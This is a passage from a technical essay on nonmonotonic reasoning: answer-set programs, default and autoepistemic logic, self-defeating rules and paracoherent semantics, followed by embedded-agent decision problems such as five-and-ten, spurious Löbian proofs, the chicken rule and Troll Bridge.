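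Lifschitz describes how answer-set programmers adopted the same style, writing effects as rules and using Reiter's default for everything else. By 2001 engineers had used it in a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if several parts of its control system failed. So the second extension in the Yale example arose because the causes were written in a way that allowed inference backward from effects. Picking an extension at random, or keeping only the conclusions both extensions shared, would have hidden that mistake.

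### What it costs to ask

Suppose that an agent's theory is a logic program without variables. We can show that an atom belongs to *some* answer set by producing one that contains it, and that it does not belong to *every* answer set by producing one that lacks it. Deciding whether an atom belongs to some answer set is NP-complete, and deciding whether it belongs to every answer set is co-NP-complete, so probably neither question has a fast general method. Gottlob showed in 1992 that the corresponding questions for propositional default theories are one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because even testing a guess requires checking what follows from what in classical logic.

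An agent that picks one extension does not have to answer either question. If all its defaults are normal, it never has to undo a step, so it needs at most about n² rounds of checking for n defaults. Finding one extension this way takes much less work than learning whether a given conclusion appears in some other extension. If the defaults are not normal, finding even one extension may require a search.

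Hanks and McDermott objected in 1986 that Reiter's policy was impractical because no procedure could isolate a single extension. Software has since solved this problem for logic programs. Lifschitz shows that Prolog runs out of memory when given the pair of mutually excluding rules, but the solver clingo prints both answer sets.

If the well-founded solution is complete, there is only one extension, so the two questions have the same answer. Denecker and colleagues note that both questions are also easier to answer in that case.

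### What would settle the choice

Whether an agent should choose between extensions depends on why there are several. Denecker and colleagues distinguish accidental conflicts from those the programmer left open on purpose. When a conflict is accidental, as in the Yale example, the programmer should study the extensions to find the fault and then repair the rules. When it is deliberate, the theory provides no basis for preferring one extension to another.

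The best action then depends on the consequences, which the theory usually does not describe. Suppose the two drivers lose c if they collide and w if they stop to talk. If each tosses a fair coin, the expected loss is c/2, so they should toss coins only if c is less than 2w. On a mountain road, c is far greater than 2w, so they should stop. A traffic law that makes everyone keep left avoids both losses if both drivers know it before they meet.

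## When there is no consistent set of conclusions

The courier who follows the self-defeating rule ¬K P → P, "If I do not derive that I take the left road, I take the left road", has no expansion, no extension and no answer set. An agent with two acceptable sets of conclusions can choose between them, but the courier has none. His design requires a correct description of what he derives, but whatever conclusions he adopts, his rule makes the description they imply wrong.

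The rule undermines itself much as the liar sentence ("This sentence is false") does. But no truth value fits the liar sentence, whereas the courier's rule is true whenever he takes the left road. A colleague who accepts the rule and knows that the courier derives nothing about his route can conclude that he takes the left road, but the courier himself can't. In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) makes the same observation about the sentence "Mr. X does not know this sentence", which Mr. X can never know, although Mr. Y can.

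### How one rule removes every conclusion

Suppose the airline clerk's program lists ten thousand flights as facts and has rules that deny every flight he cannot derive. The program is stratified, so it has exactly one answer set. Someone then adds the courier's rule, P ← not P.

A candidate passes the Gelfond-Lifschitz test only if the test derives exactly what the candidate contains. The flights can match, but P cannot, because the test derives P exactly when the candidate lacks it. Every candidate therefore fails. Apt and Bol point out that the same thing happens when the rule "P if not P" is added to any stratified program that does not mention P.

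If a conclusion is any sentence that belongs to at least one answer set, the clerk then concludes nothing. If it must belong to every answer set, he concludes every sentence, because there is no answer set without it. He would assert both that there is a flight from Vancouver to New York and that there isn't. Adding the rule to a consistent theory in Moore's logic or Reiter's has the same effect. In provability logic, the equation for P has its own solution, and the solutions for the flights don't change.

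The truck driver's two rules, Cross ← not Unsafe and Unsafe ← Cross, have the same effect as P ← not P, which few people would write on purpose. A longer loop could run through a hundred rules by different authors, even if each rule is sensible on its own.

### Treating the failure as information

Sometimes a program should have no solution. When the ferry is cancelled, the truck driver's planning program has no answer set because no plan gets the truck across. Some designers of proof-searching agents deliberately build in a conflict. Under the chicken rule, for example, an agent takes an action if it proves that it won't take that action.

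For the clerk, the failure correctly indicates a mistake, but he can't answer any question about flights until someone fixes it. A mistake and an impossible plan also produce the same output, "no answer set", which doesn't show a designer which rule is at fault.

She could delete one rule at a time and run the test again. This works in the clerk's program, where deleting a flight changes nothing and deleting the courier's rule restores the answer set. It fails if the program contains two unrelated self-defeating rules, since no single deletion removes both. Deleting part of a program can also eliminate its only answer set. The program P ← not P, P ← Q, Q has the answer set {P, Q}, because P follows from Q without the first rule. If she deletes the fact Q, the program has no answer set.

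### Restricting the rules

A designer can instead keep to a class of theories that always have a solution. Reiter proved that normal default theories are one such class, and there are several others for logic programs and for Moore's logic.

| Restriction | Guarantee | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Normal defaults | at least one extension | exceptions written into a justification |
| Stratified programs | exactly one answer set | every loop through "not", so also choice rules and constraints |
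| Locally stratified programs | exactly one answer set | loops through "not" among individual atoms |
| Call-consistent programs | at least one answer set | loops with an odd number of "nots", so also constraints |
| Stratified theories in Moore's logic | exactly one expansion, if the theory is consistent | K applied to anything that lower layers have not settled |

All of these restrictions exclude the courier's rule, so the clerk keeps his flights. They differ in what else they exclude.

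Gelfond's proof for Moore's logic shows why layers help. Any assignment of truth values that satisfies the lower layers can also satisfy the next layer if we set every basic sentence that layer can conclude to true, because each of its rules concludes at least one such sentence. A new layer therefore never contradicts the layers below it. The argument would fail for a constraint, which has no conclusion to make true, and Gelfond allows constraints only in the bottom layer, where K does not appear. A designer who follows his advice therefore cannot write the constraint "discard any plan in which I do not derive that I get across".

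Apt and Bol illustrate the step from stratification to local stratification with a program in which 0 is even, and the number after X is even if X is not. The relation "even" depends on itself through "not", so the program is not stratified, but no individual number's evenness depends on itself. Teodor Przymusinski therefore sorted individual atoms, rather than whole relations, into layers.

This test is still too strict for some harmless programs. Suppose the programmer writes the rule as "Y is even if Y comes after X and X is not even". One instance is "0 is even if 0 comes after 0 and 0 is not even", which has the form of a self-defeating rule. This instance never applies, because 0 does not come after itself, but the program is no longer locally stratified. Halina Przymusinska and Przymusinski handled such cases by discarding rules with false conditions before looking for loops.

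Call-consistency also permits loops with an even number of "nots". In the simplest case, each rule in the loop has one condition. If we guess the value of one atom and follow the rules around the loop, each "not" reverses the value. An even number of reversals returns us to our guess, while an odd number gives its opposite. The mutually excluding pair has two "nots", so it is allowed. Phan Minh Dung proved in 1992 that every call-consistent program has an answer set.

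*On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬* (2025) connects this condition to a theorem about Boolean networks, which are sets of on-off switches whose settings depend on one another. If no loop contains an odd number of reversals and we update one switch at a time, then from any starting state some sequence of updates leads to a state that no longer changes. The truck driver example contains a loop with one reversal, and the driver alternates endlessly between crossing and not crossing.

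An odd loop need not be fatal, however. *Characterizing and computing stable models of logic programs* (2014) calls Dung's condition "quite restrictive" because many programs that violate it have answer sets. Here is a small new example:

- P ← not P, not Q
- Q ← not R
- R ← not Q

The last two rules allow either Q or R. If we choose R, the first rule acts like P ← not P, and the candidate fails. Choosing Q disables the first rule, so {Q} is an answer set. In *On the existence of stable models of non-stratified logic programs*, Costantini calls such a connection between loops a handle and proves that a program has an answer set if every odd loop has a suitable path of handles. The courier's rule in the clerk's program has no handle.

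### Accepting a weaker solution

A designer who cannot rule out odd loops can use a weaker definition of a solution. The well-founded semantics, for example, leaves only P undecided in the clerk's program and settles every flight. But it also leaves every choice rule undecided, so it is a poor replacement for answer sets in planning.

Paracoherent answer sets keep the choices. Chiaki Sakama and Katsumi Inoue introduced the original version, semi-stable models, in 1995. Amendola, Dodaro and colleagues (2017), in *On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets*, explain how they work. For every atom C there is a second atom, K C, meaning "C is believed". A rule A ← B, not C no longer forces A once B is derived. Instead there are two options:

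- Apply the rule, which yields A and forbids deriving C.
- Mark C as believed, which disables the rule.

A candidate's gap is the set of atoms that are believed but not derived. A candidate is a semi-stable model if no other candidate's gap is a proper subset of its gap. An ordinary answer set has an empty gap, so if a program has answer sets, its semi-stable models correspond to them.

For P ← not P, applying the rule would yield P and also forbid it. The remaining option is to mark P as believed, so the gap is {P}. Amendola and colleagues give an example that combines such a rule with an ordinary choice:

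- B ← not A
- C ← not B
- A ← C
- D ← not D

Without the last rule, the answer sets are {B} and {A, C}. With it, there are no answer sets, but there are three candidates for a semi-stable model.

| Derived | Believed but not derived | Semi-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, D | no, because the gap is too large |
| B | D | yes |
| A, C | D | yes |

Both original solutions reappear, each with a note that D is problematic. In a new calculation, the well-founded semantics leaves all four atoms undecided.

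In the last row, C is also, oddly, derived but not believed, because a semi-stable model marks an atom as believed only if some rule requires it. In 2010 Amendola's co-workers on the theory proposed semi-equilibrium models, which add the principle that whatever holds is believed. According to *Paracoherent Answer Set Semantics meets Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), only these two semantics have all five properties that researchers wanted: (1) every consistent answer set corresponds to a paracoherent one; (2) if answer sets exist, there are no other paracoherent ones; (3) a paracoherent answer set exists whenever some assignment of truth values satisfies the rules with "not" read as ordinary negation; (4) as few atoms as possible are left in the gap; and (5) every true atom has a derivation.

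With ordinary answer sets, one can split a program into layers and solve them in turn. *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources* (2019) notes that this doesn't work in general for semi-equilibrium models. A variant called split semi-equilibrium models restores a form of it.

The result suits the clerk. He gets his flights back, and the designer can use the gap {P} to find the faulty rule. It works less well for the courier. He counts P as believed, which disables his rule, but he has no derivation of P. If K P means "I derive P", his self-description is still false, though now only about P.

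This repair can be dangerous when applied to a constraint, as a new calculation for the cancelled ferry example shows. The truck driver's program contains the constraint "← not Across" and the fact Cancelled. The constraint has no conclusion, so the only option under the definition is to mark Across as believed. The driver takes the bridge in one paracoherent answer set and the ferry in another, and in both he believes without any derivation that he gets across. A system that used the second set as a plan would send him to a ferry that is not running. A designer should therefore allow gaps for ordinary rules but not for constraints.

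Paracoherent answer sets are also hard to compute. Amendola and colleagues find one by computing a candidate and then repeatedly searching for another with a smaller gap, so the number of candidates never exceeds the number of atoms in the program. On 157 benchmark problems, their best methods found a semi-stable model for 78 and a semi-equilibrium model for 18 within the time allowed, while a simpler method that lists every candidate solved none.

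### When K applies to names of sentences

In Moore's logic K is an operator, which goes in front of a sentence as "not" does. This is too weak for an agent that has to talk about all of its knowledge at once. Bolander imagines a user asking a robot to move a striped block that the robot has no record of. The robot should notice that it knows nothing about the block and ask where the block is. To express that it knows nothing about the block, the robot needs K as a predicate, which applies to the *names* of sentences. It can then use a variable: "For every x, if x is about the striped block, I do not know x."

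The diagonal lemma now applies to K as it did to □. It yields a sentence β, which Bolander calls a knower sentence, that is provably equivalent to ¬K β. One direction of this equivalence, ¬K β → β, is a self-defeating rule that follows from the lemma without anyone adding it.

Whether β leads to a contradiction depends on which general principles about knowledge the agent accepts. Richard Montague in 1963 and Richmond Thomason in 1980 each found a set of plausible principles that does, and Bolander added a third. The table lists the principles each result uses, as Bolander formulates them.

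| Principle | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| K φ → φ | yes | | |
| K(K φ → φ) | yes | yes | |
| K φ, if φ is a theorem of basic arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| K(φ → ψ) → (K φ → K ψ) | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬(K φ ∧ K ¬φ) | | yes | yes |
| K φ → K K φ | | yes | yes |
| ¬K φ → K ¬K φ | | | yes |

Montague's result concerns knowledge and uses a sentence β that is true exactly when the agent does not know β. If the agent knows β, then β is true, so the agent does not know β, which is a contradiction. Therefore the agent does not know β, so β is true. But the agent knows every principle used in this argument, so it can use the same argument to come to know β, which contradicts the conclusion that it does not know β.

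Thomason's result concerns belief, which may be false. An agent that merely believes its beliefs are true can still conclude both β and ¬K β by the same reasoning. Since it believes β, it also believes K β, so it has contradictory beliefs.

Bolander's result holds without assuming that the agent trusts its beliefs. The sentence β is equivalent to ¬K β, so if the agent believed β, it would also believe ¬K β. By introspection it would believe K β as well. Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe β. Then, by the last principle in the table, it believes ¬K β and therefore β, which is a contradiction.

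Moore's ideal agent satisfies all the principles Bolander uses, as long as its beliefs are consistent. It avoids the contradiction because its language contains no sentence like β. The language of Peano arithmetic does contain one, but Peano arithmetic can't prove every instance of □φ → φ. It also can't prove that it is consistent, or that any particular sentence is unprovable.

Even an ordinary sentence such as "I know nothing about the striped block" can cause a contradiction. The sentence is itself about the striped block, so if the robot knows it, the robot does not know it. Bolander first limits the claim to sentences that do not contain K. This removes the self-reference, but the claim is still false because the robot knows the logical truth that the block is on the floor or not on the floor. He therefore limits the claim further, to basic sentences and their negations.

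A more general remedy is to keep all the principles but restrict the sentences they apply to. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's principles are consistent when restricted to "regular" sentences, in which K never applies to a variable. But regular sentences can't express claims about everything an agent knows, so an agent limited to them might as well use an operator.

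Bolander extends the result by drawing a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences its truth depends on. Arrows run from K φ to φ and from a general statement to its instances. If no path goes on forever, we can work out the truth values backward from the ends of the paths. He proves that all seven principles are consistent together for what he calls protected sentences. In these, K may apply to a variable x only inside a statement of the form "for every x in this set, …", where the set contains only regular sentences.

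The robot can then reason about "I have no contradictory regular beliefs", but not about "I have no contradictory beliefs". It can also reason about common knowledge of a regular sentence, where everyone in a group knows the sentence, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The knower sentences that the diagonal lemma produces are not protected.

Bolander compares this with the theorems about logic programs, which restrict the use of "not", whereas his own restrict "every". Slightly looser versions of his condition fail, and there is no best one. Largest possible sets of safe instances exist, but Vann McGee showed in 1992 that no algorithm can list one. A designer therefore has to settle for a class that covers what the agent needs to express.

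### Can an agent detect its own case?

An agent with a finite program can use a solver to check whether the program has an answer set before relying on it. This check has to run outside the program, because a program with no answer set has no conclusions, and so cannot conclude that it has none. The agent also needs a fallback, such as the well-founded solution. An agent with inconsistent principles about K is worse off because it can derive every sentence, including "I am consistent", and so cannot use its own derivations to tell whether it is consistent.

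A computer can check a program for odd loops in time roughly proportional to the program's size. If it finds none, the program has an answer set. If it finds one, the program may still have an answer set, but finding out may require searching through a great many candidates.

For normal programs without variables, deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete. If the agent's program has an answer set, a solver can prove it by producing one, which the agent can easily check. If the program has none, which is the fault the agent was looking for, there is probably no comparably short proof in general.

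Gottlob showed in 1992 that deciding whether a default theory or a theory in Moore's logic has a consistent set of conclusions is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. Even a "yes" answer is hard to check, and in practice a solver has to run one search inside another.

Programs can also be infinite, and even a finite program with variables can describe infinitely many atoms, as the one about even numbers does. Wiktor Marek, Anil Nerode and Jeffrey Remmel studied recursive programs, which may have infinitely many rules as long as a computer can check whether any given rule belongs to the program. They matched the answer sets of such a program with the infinite paths through a tree that a computer can describe. Deciding whether such a path exists is complete for the class Σ¹₁, which makes it far harder than the halting problem. No general method can confirm every "yes" answer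 or every "no" answer, even with unlimited time.

Looking for loops does not help here either, as a new example adapted from a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows. Imagine an endless line of couriers. Each takes the left road if there is at least one courier behind him who cannot be shown to take it:

Pᵢ ← not Pⱼ, for every j greater than i.

No courier's choice depends on itself, so there are no loops, but there is still no answer set. If a candidate leaves out infinitely many couriers, then every courier has one of them behind him, so the test derives that all the couriers take the left road, including those the candidate left out. If it leaves out only finitely many, then beyond some point every courier takes the left road, but those couriers have no reason to, because no one behind them is left out. A finite line would have exactly one answer set, in which everyone but the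 last courier takes the left road.

The trouble comes from each courier depending on infinitely many others. *On finitely recursive programs* (2009) studies infinite programs in which each atom depends on only finitely many atoms. If such a program has no answer set, then some finite part of it has none either. This is because we can divide the program into larger and larger finite parts, each containing everything that its atoms depend on. If every part has an answer set, we can choose answer sets that extend one another, and together they form an answer set for the whole program. An agent with such a program can therefore test one part after another, and it will eventually find out if the program has no answer set. If the program does have one, the testing never ends.

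## Proofs about one's own action that make themselves true

An embedded decision procedure can reason about itself as well as the rest of the world, so it may be able to prove things about its own choice. Slepnev (2010) described a simple procedure of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent and its world are deterministic programs, and the agent can read the code of both. It searches for every proof, up to a certain length, of a statement of the form "if I do a, I get u", where u is a payoff. It then takes the action from the proved statement with the highest u.

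In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, no matter what Y is. The agent takes only one action, so its conditional statements about the others all have a false condition. Such a statement can be true, and even provable, without describing what the action would lead to. A commenter on Slepnev's essay gave the example of a world that pays $1,000 for the first action and $5 for any other. An agent that believes "the first action pays $1 and the second pays $5" takes the second and gets $5. Both of its beliefs are then true as classical conditionals, although it got $995 less than it could have.

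### Taking the smaller bill

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, analyse an agent with this program:

- Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x is greater than y.
- If the search finds one, take the five. Otherwise, take the ten.

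The agent gets whichever bill it takes. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail. To see why, let P be the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is true because its condition is false.
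4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning from the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true, so the agent cannot discover a mistake by thinking longer. The agent also never takes the ten, so it never gets evidence of what taking it would have paid.

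### The order of the search

The program above treats the bills differently, because it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. An agent could instead try to prove the payoff of each bill and take the better one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this can also fail if the agent uses the first payoff it proves for each action.

Suppose the agent can prove that it takes the five. It can then prove that it does not take the ten, and therefore that it gets $0 if it takes the ten. If it finds this proof before the proof that taking the ten gets it $10, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the five. So "I take the five" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

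This argument requires the agent to know the order in which it searches for proofs. Otherwise, it cannot infer "I find that proof first" from "a proof exists". If that inference were always valid, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen works out the result for agents that go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and ask an oracle whether each one is provable. Applied to the two bills, with ties going to the ten, his theorem implies that the agent takes the five if and only if the first payoff it tests for the ten is below both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the five. For instance, it takes the five if it first tests $5 for the five and $0 for the ten, but takes the ten if it first tests $10 for both.

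Looking for short proofs first works in the simple version of the problem because the genuine proofs are very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) explains why this is unreliable. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof has to include the steps of that calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof doesn't require working out what happens if the agent takes the ten, so its length hardly changes. If the calculation results in a payment of $0 instead of $10, the agent may make the right choice, but it does so because of the spurious proof.

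An agent that checks whether proofs are valid can still be led to take the five. Slepnev imagines a second program that gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks and acts on if it validly shows that some action is best. The second program searches for a proof that taking the five pays $5 and that no other action pays more. If such a proof exists, the agent acts on it and makes its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof does exist.

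### Forced, permitted or blocked

The agent's program makes P self-supporting, because arithmetic proves □P → P. To compare the logics, we can write the program as two rules, K P → Five and ¬K P → Ten, and add the assumptions that the agent takes only one bill and gets the bill it takes. The results below are new calculations.

| Account | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Provability logic | takes the five |
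| Moore's expansions | takes the five in one, the ten in the other |
| Reiter's extensions | takes the ten |
| Well-founded semantics | takes the ten |

Löb's theorem forces the bad proof. Moore's logic permits it, because an agent that believes P takes the five, which makes P true. Default logic blocks it by requiring beliefs to be grounded. The agent can derive P only from Five and Five only from P, so it derives neither and takes the ten.

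Moore's agent has a choice only because its language lacks self-referring sentences. Bolander showed that such sentences would make the agent's principles about belief inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the same result using Löb's theorem. The principles imply K⊥ → ⊥, meaning that the agent does not believe a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then yields ⊥. An agent that can read its own code can usually form self-referring sentences, so it cannot simply adopt Moore's logic.

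Requiring groundedness would also block the proof by which two FairBots cooperate. That good proof and the bad proof of P both depend on working out what would follow if a proof existed. But the FairBots prove something about the actions they take, while P includes a claim about an action that the agent does not take. Groundedness does not take this difference into account.

### When the agent knows its whole decision rule

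The grounded agent takes the ten in this calculation partly because its program responds to only one statement. A more realistic agent follows a general rule, "if I derive that one action pays more than another, I take the one that pays more." We can express this with a pair of defaults for all payoffs x and y:

- From "Five pays x" and "Ten pays y", where x is greater than y, conclude Five.
- From "Five pays x" and "Ten pays y", where y is greater than x, conclude Ten.

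Here "Five pays x" is short for the conditional "if I take the five, I get x". A new calculation shows that the problem then returns, because the theory has no consistent extension. The agent derives from the world's code that Five pays $5 and Ten pays $10, so it concludes Ten, and therefore that it does not take the five. This makes every conditional about taking the five true, including "Five pays $20". Since $20 is more than $10, the agent also concludes Five, which contradicts Ten.

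Every step of this derivation is grounded, because the agent derives Ten from accurate conditionals before it derives anything false about the five. Groundedness is therefore not enough to prevent the contradiction. The contradiction disappears if the agent considers no payoff above $10, but agents usually consider payoffs higher than the one they get.

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these agents with Slepnev, pointed out the same contradiction when a commenter wrote Slepnev's decision rule as an axiom. He advised keeping the rule out of the theory the agent uses to derive its conditionals. A designer can still use the rule outside that theory to check how the agent behaves.

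This advice is easy to follow if someone gives the agent a list of axioms, but an agent that reads its own code can derive the rule from that code. Benson-Tilsen considers another way to keep the agent's choice out of its calculations, which is for the agent to work out what *any* program that took the ten would receive. This gives the right payoffs for the two bills. But he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction, and such an agent has to reason about what its own program does.

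Slepnev's original agent avoids the contradiction in a different way. It searches all short proofs and acts on the highest payoff it finds. If it proved that it would not take the five, an extra step would prove that taking the five pays a million dollars, so it would take the five. Peano arithmetic would then have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent cannot find such a proof, at least not one short enough for the extra step to fit within the search's length limit.

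### The chicken rule

In 2011 Nesov turned this protection into an explicit rule, which people call "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses it as the first step of an agent that can ask an oracle what a formal system proves:

1. If the system proves that I do not do some action, do that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that the system proves "if I do this action, I get this payoff".
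3. Do the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system proves that taking the ten pays $0. It also proves from the world's code that taking the ten pays $10, so it proves that the agent does not take the ten. The first step then makes the agent take an action that the system has proved it does not take. This cannot happen if the system proves only truths, so the agent finds only the actual payoffs and takes the ten.

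The rule also keeps the agent from knowing its choice in advance. If the agent proved that it takes the ten, it would also have proved that it does not take the five, and the rule would then make it take the five. Someone who reasons in a stronger system can prove that the agent takes the ten, but the agent cannot prove this in its own system.

In a new calculation, the chicken rule turns out to make the agent's choice an instance of the self-defeating rule. If the agent applies the rule to the five first, it takes the ten exactly when it cannot prove that it takes the ten:

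Ten ↔ ¬□Ten.

This is the courier's equation from provability logic, and its solution is true but unprovable. The chicken rule works for a proof searcher because it need not know what it will do, but Moore's ideal agent could not use the rule. If that agent took the ten, it would believe that it did not take the five, and the rule would make it take the five. With the rule, the agent's only expansion contains every sentence.

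Benson-Tilsen proves that only one search order guarantees the best result for his class of agents if the designer knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs. The agent must test the highest possible payoff first for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it would not do an action, every payoff for that action would be provable, and it would store the highest one.

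He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its code would delete the rule.

The rule has another drawback. In the worlds of provability logic, the agent takes the five only at world 0, where arithmetic proves everything, including that the agent does not take the five. So when the agent works out what follows from taking the five, it considers only situations in which arithmetic is inconsistent and the chicken rule makes it take the five. This does no harm here, since the five pays $5 in every situation, but it can do harm if the payoff depends on why the agent acts.

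### Deliberation and self-prediction

Philosophers have long debated whether people making a choice must be ignorant of what they will choose. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that one cannot coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what one will do. He was replying to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had argued in 2002 that nobody had made a compelling case for this thesis and that it would matter less for theories of rational choice than its supporters claimed. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, lists Wolfgang Spohn, Itzhak Gilboa and Huw Price among its other defenders and rejects many of their arguments.

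One of these arguments concerns betting. Suppose we measure a traveller's confidence that he will take the left road by the odds at which he would bet on it. If the stakes are high enough, he can accept the bet and then take the left road to win. His willingness to bet then shows what he wants rather than what he expects. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, conclude that the thesis holds if we define probabilities by bets, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition. They think many of the disagreements are about terminology.

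The five-and-ten agent is a difficult case for the claim that self-prediction is incoherent. Peano arithmetic proves which bill the agent takes, and the agent could have this proof before acting and still believe nothing false. Its mistake is to treat a consequence of the prediction as a reason for the choice. Levi could reply that an action the agent has ruled out is no longer an option for it, but the agent's program still compares the two bills.

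*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting an action from deciding on it, a distinction the five-and-ten agent misses. Both give you a view of your own future, but a decision bases that view on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. In one of the paper's examples, neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without having decided to take it. The five-and-ten agent takes the five because it believes the ten pays nothing, and it believes this only because it takes the five.

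*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers the weaker claim that if an agent is free to choose, its action may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about the agent and even if it does not choose at random. A simple example is an agent that does the opposite of whatever anyone tells it it will do. As Demski and Garrabrant note, a predictor that announces its prediction to such an agent will be wrong, so an accurate predictor must not tell the agent its prediction. The chicken rule makes an agent act against its own proofs in the same way. By contrast, an agent that acts as predicted gives the predictor some control over it, since the predictor can choose which self-fulfilling prediction to announce.

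*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent should use self-fulfilling predictions instead of avoiding them. If several predictions would each come true if the agent believed them, it should believe the most useful one. Moore's logic permits this, because the agent could pick the expansion in which it takes the ten. According to the essay, however, Löb's theorem restricts the choice more. An agent that believes "if I believe P, then P" must eventually believe P, so it can choose only for a while, and several beliefs of this kind might contradict one another.

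### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". Demski presents the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0.

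The agent goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest. For each one, it checks whether it can prove that crossing gives that payoff, and then whether it can prove that staying does. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. Testing the highest payoff first has the same effect as the chicken rule, so the agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem. At the bridge, however, it reasons as follows in Peano arithmetic, where Cross → −10 means "if I cross, I get −10".

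1. Suppose that Cross → −10 is provable and that I cross.
2. I can always prove that staying gives 0, so I would never get as far as testing −10. I must have crossed because I proved Cross → 10 or Cross → 0.
3. Either of these, together with Cross → −10, proves that I do not cross.
4. Cross → 10 is then provable too, because its condition is provably false. Arithmetic can prove that I find this proof and cross. It therefore proves both that I cross and that I do not, so it is inconsistent.
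5. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if Cross → −10 is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent proves that crossing gives −10 and staying gives 0, so it stays. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the troll would never have blown up the bridge.

A new, shorter calculation using the numbered worlds of provability logic gives the same result. At world 0 everything is provable, so the agent crosses, and the bridge explodes because arithmetic is inconsistent there. Every higher world has access to world 0, so at all of them the agent can prove neither Cross → 10 nor Cross → 0, and it stays.

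### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski objects to the proof-searching agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed. The agent seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something it controls by crossing. Demski does not blame it for not crossing, since it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

Some commenters on the essay defend the agent. One summarizes its reasoning roughly as follows: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which requires proving that I am consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove that. Another replies that an observer who sees the agent start to cross should draw this conclusion, but the agent should not use it while deciding.

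Eisenstat's own account supports the second commenter. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he points out that the argument reasons backward from the action to the proof search that caused it. In a causal model, one cuts the links between an action and its causes before asking what the action would cause. Eisenstat says there is not yet a good equivalent of this for logic.

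Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving his queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that poor players would bungle the checkmate, so he should not make the move. After an exchange with a commenter, Demski conceded that a strange-looking move can be a good reason to expect further mistakes. He still thinks the player's reasoning is unreasonable if the move looks bad *only* because the player expects to make mistakes after it.

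The case against the agent is stronger if it uses probabilities. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or stays if there is a tie. It also has a chicken rule, under which it takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

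If the agent has proved Cross → −10, then crossing has a lower expected payoff than staying. The agent would therefore cross only because of the chicken rule, and if it did, the bridge would explode. So a proof of Cross → −10 would again make Cross → −10 true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, no matter how unlikely it previously thought it was that its own logic would fail.

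The same argument works if the explosion means a loss of only 0.000001. The agent then gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a trivial loss, although its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe. This looks like a real mistake, because the agent is supposed to weigh risks, so we can no longer defend it by saying that it needs a proof of safety.

One commenter suggested that the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. It would also need a way to tell which lines of thought to avoid, which is itself a difficult problem.

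### Trying every action now and then

Self-knowledge also creates a problem for ordinary probability. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If an agent is certain that it will not do A, this calculation becomes 0/0, so the expected payoff of doing A is undefined.

An agent that gives every action a small probability can complete the calculation but may still get an unreasonable answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, so it expects going right to end badly. If this expectation is why it always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

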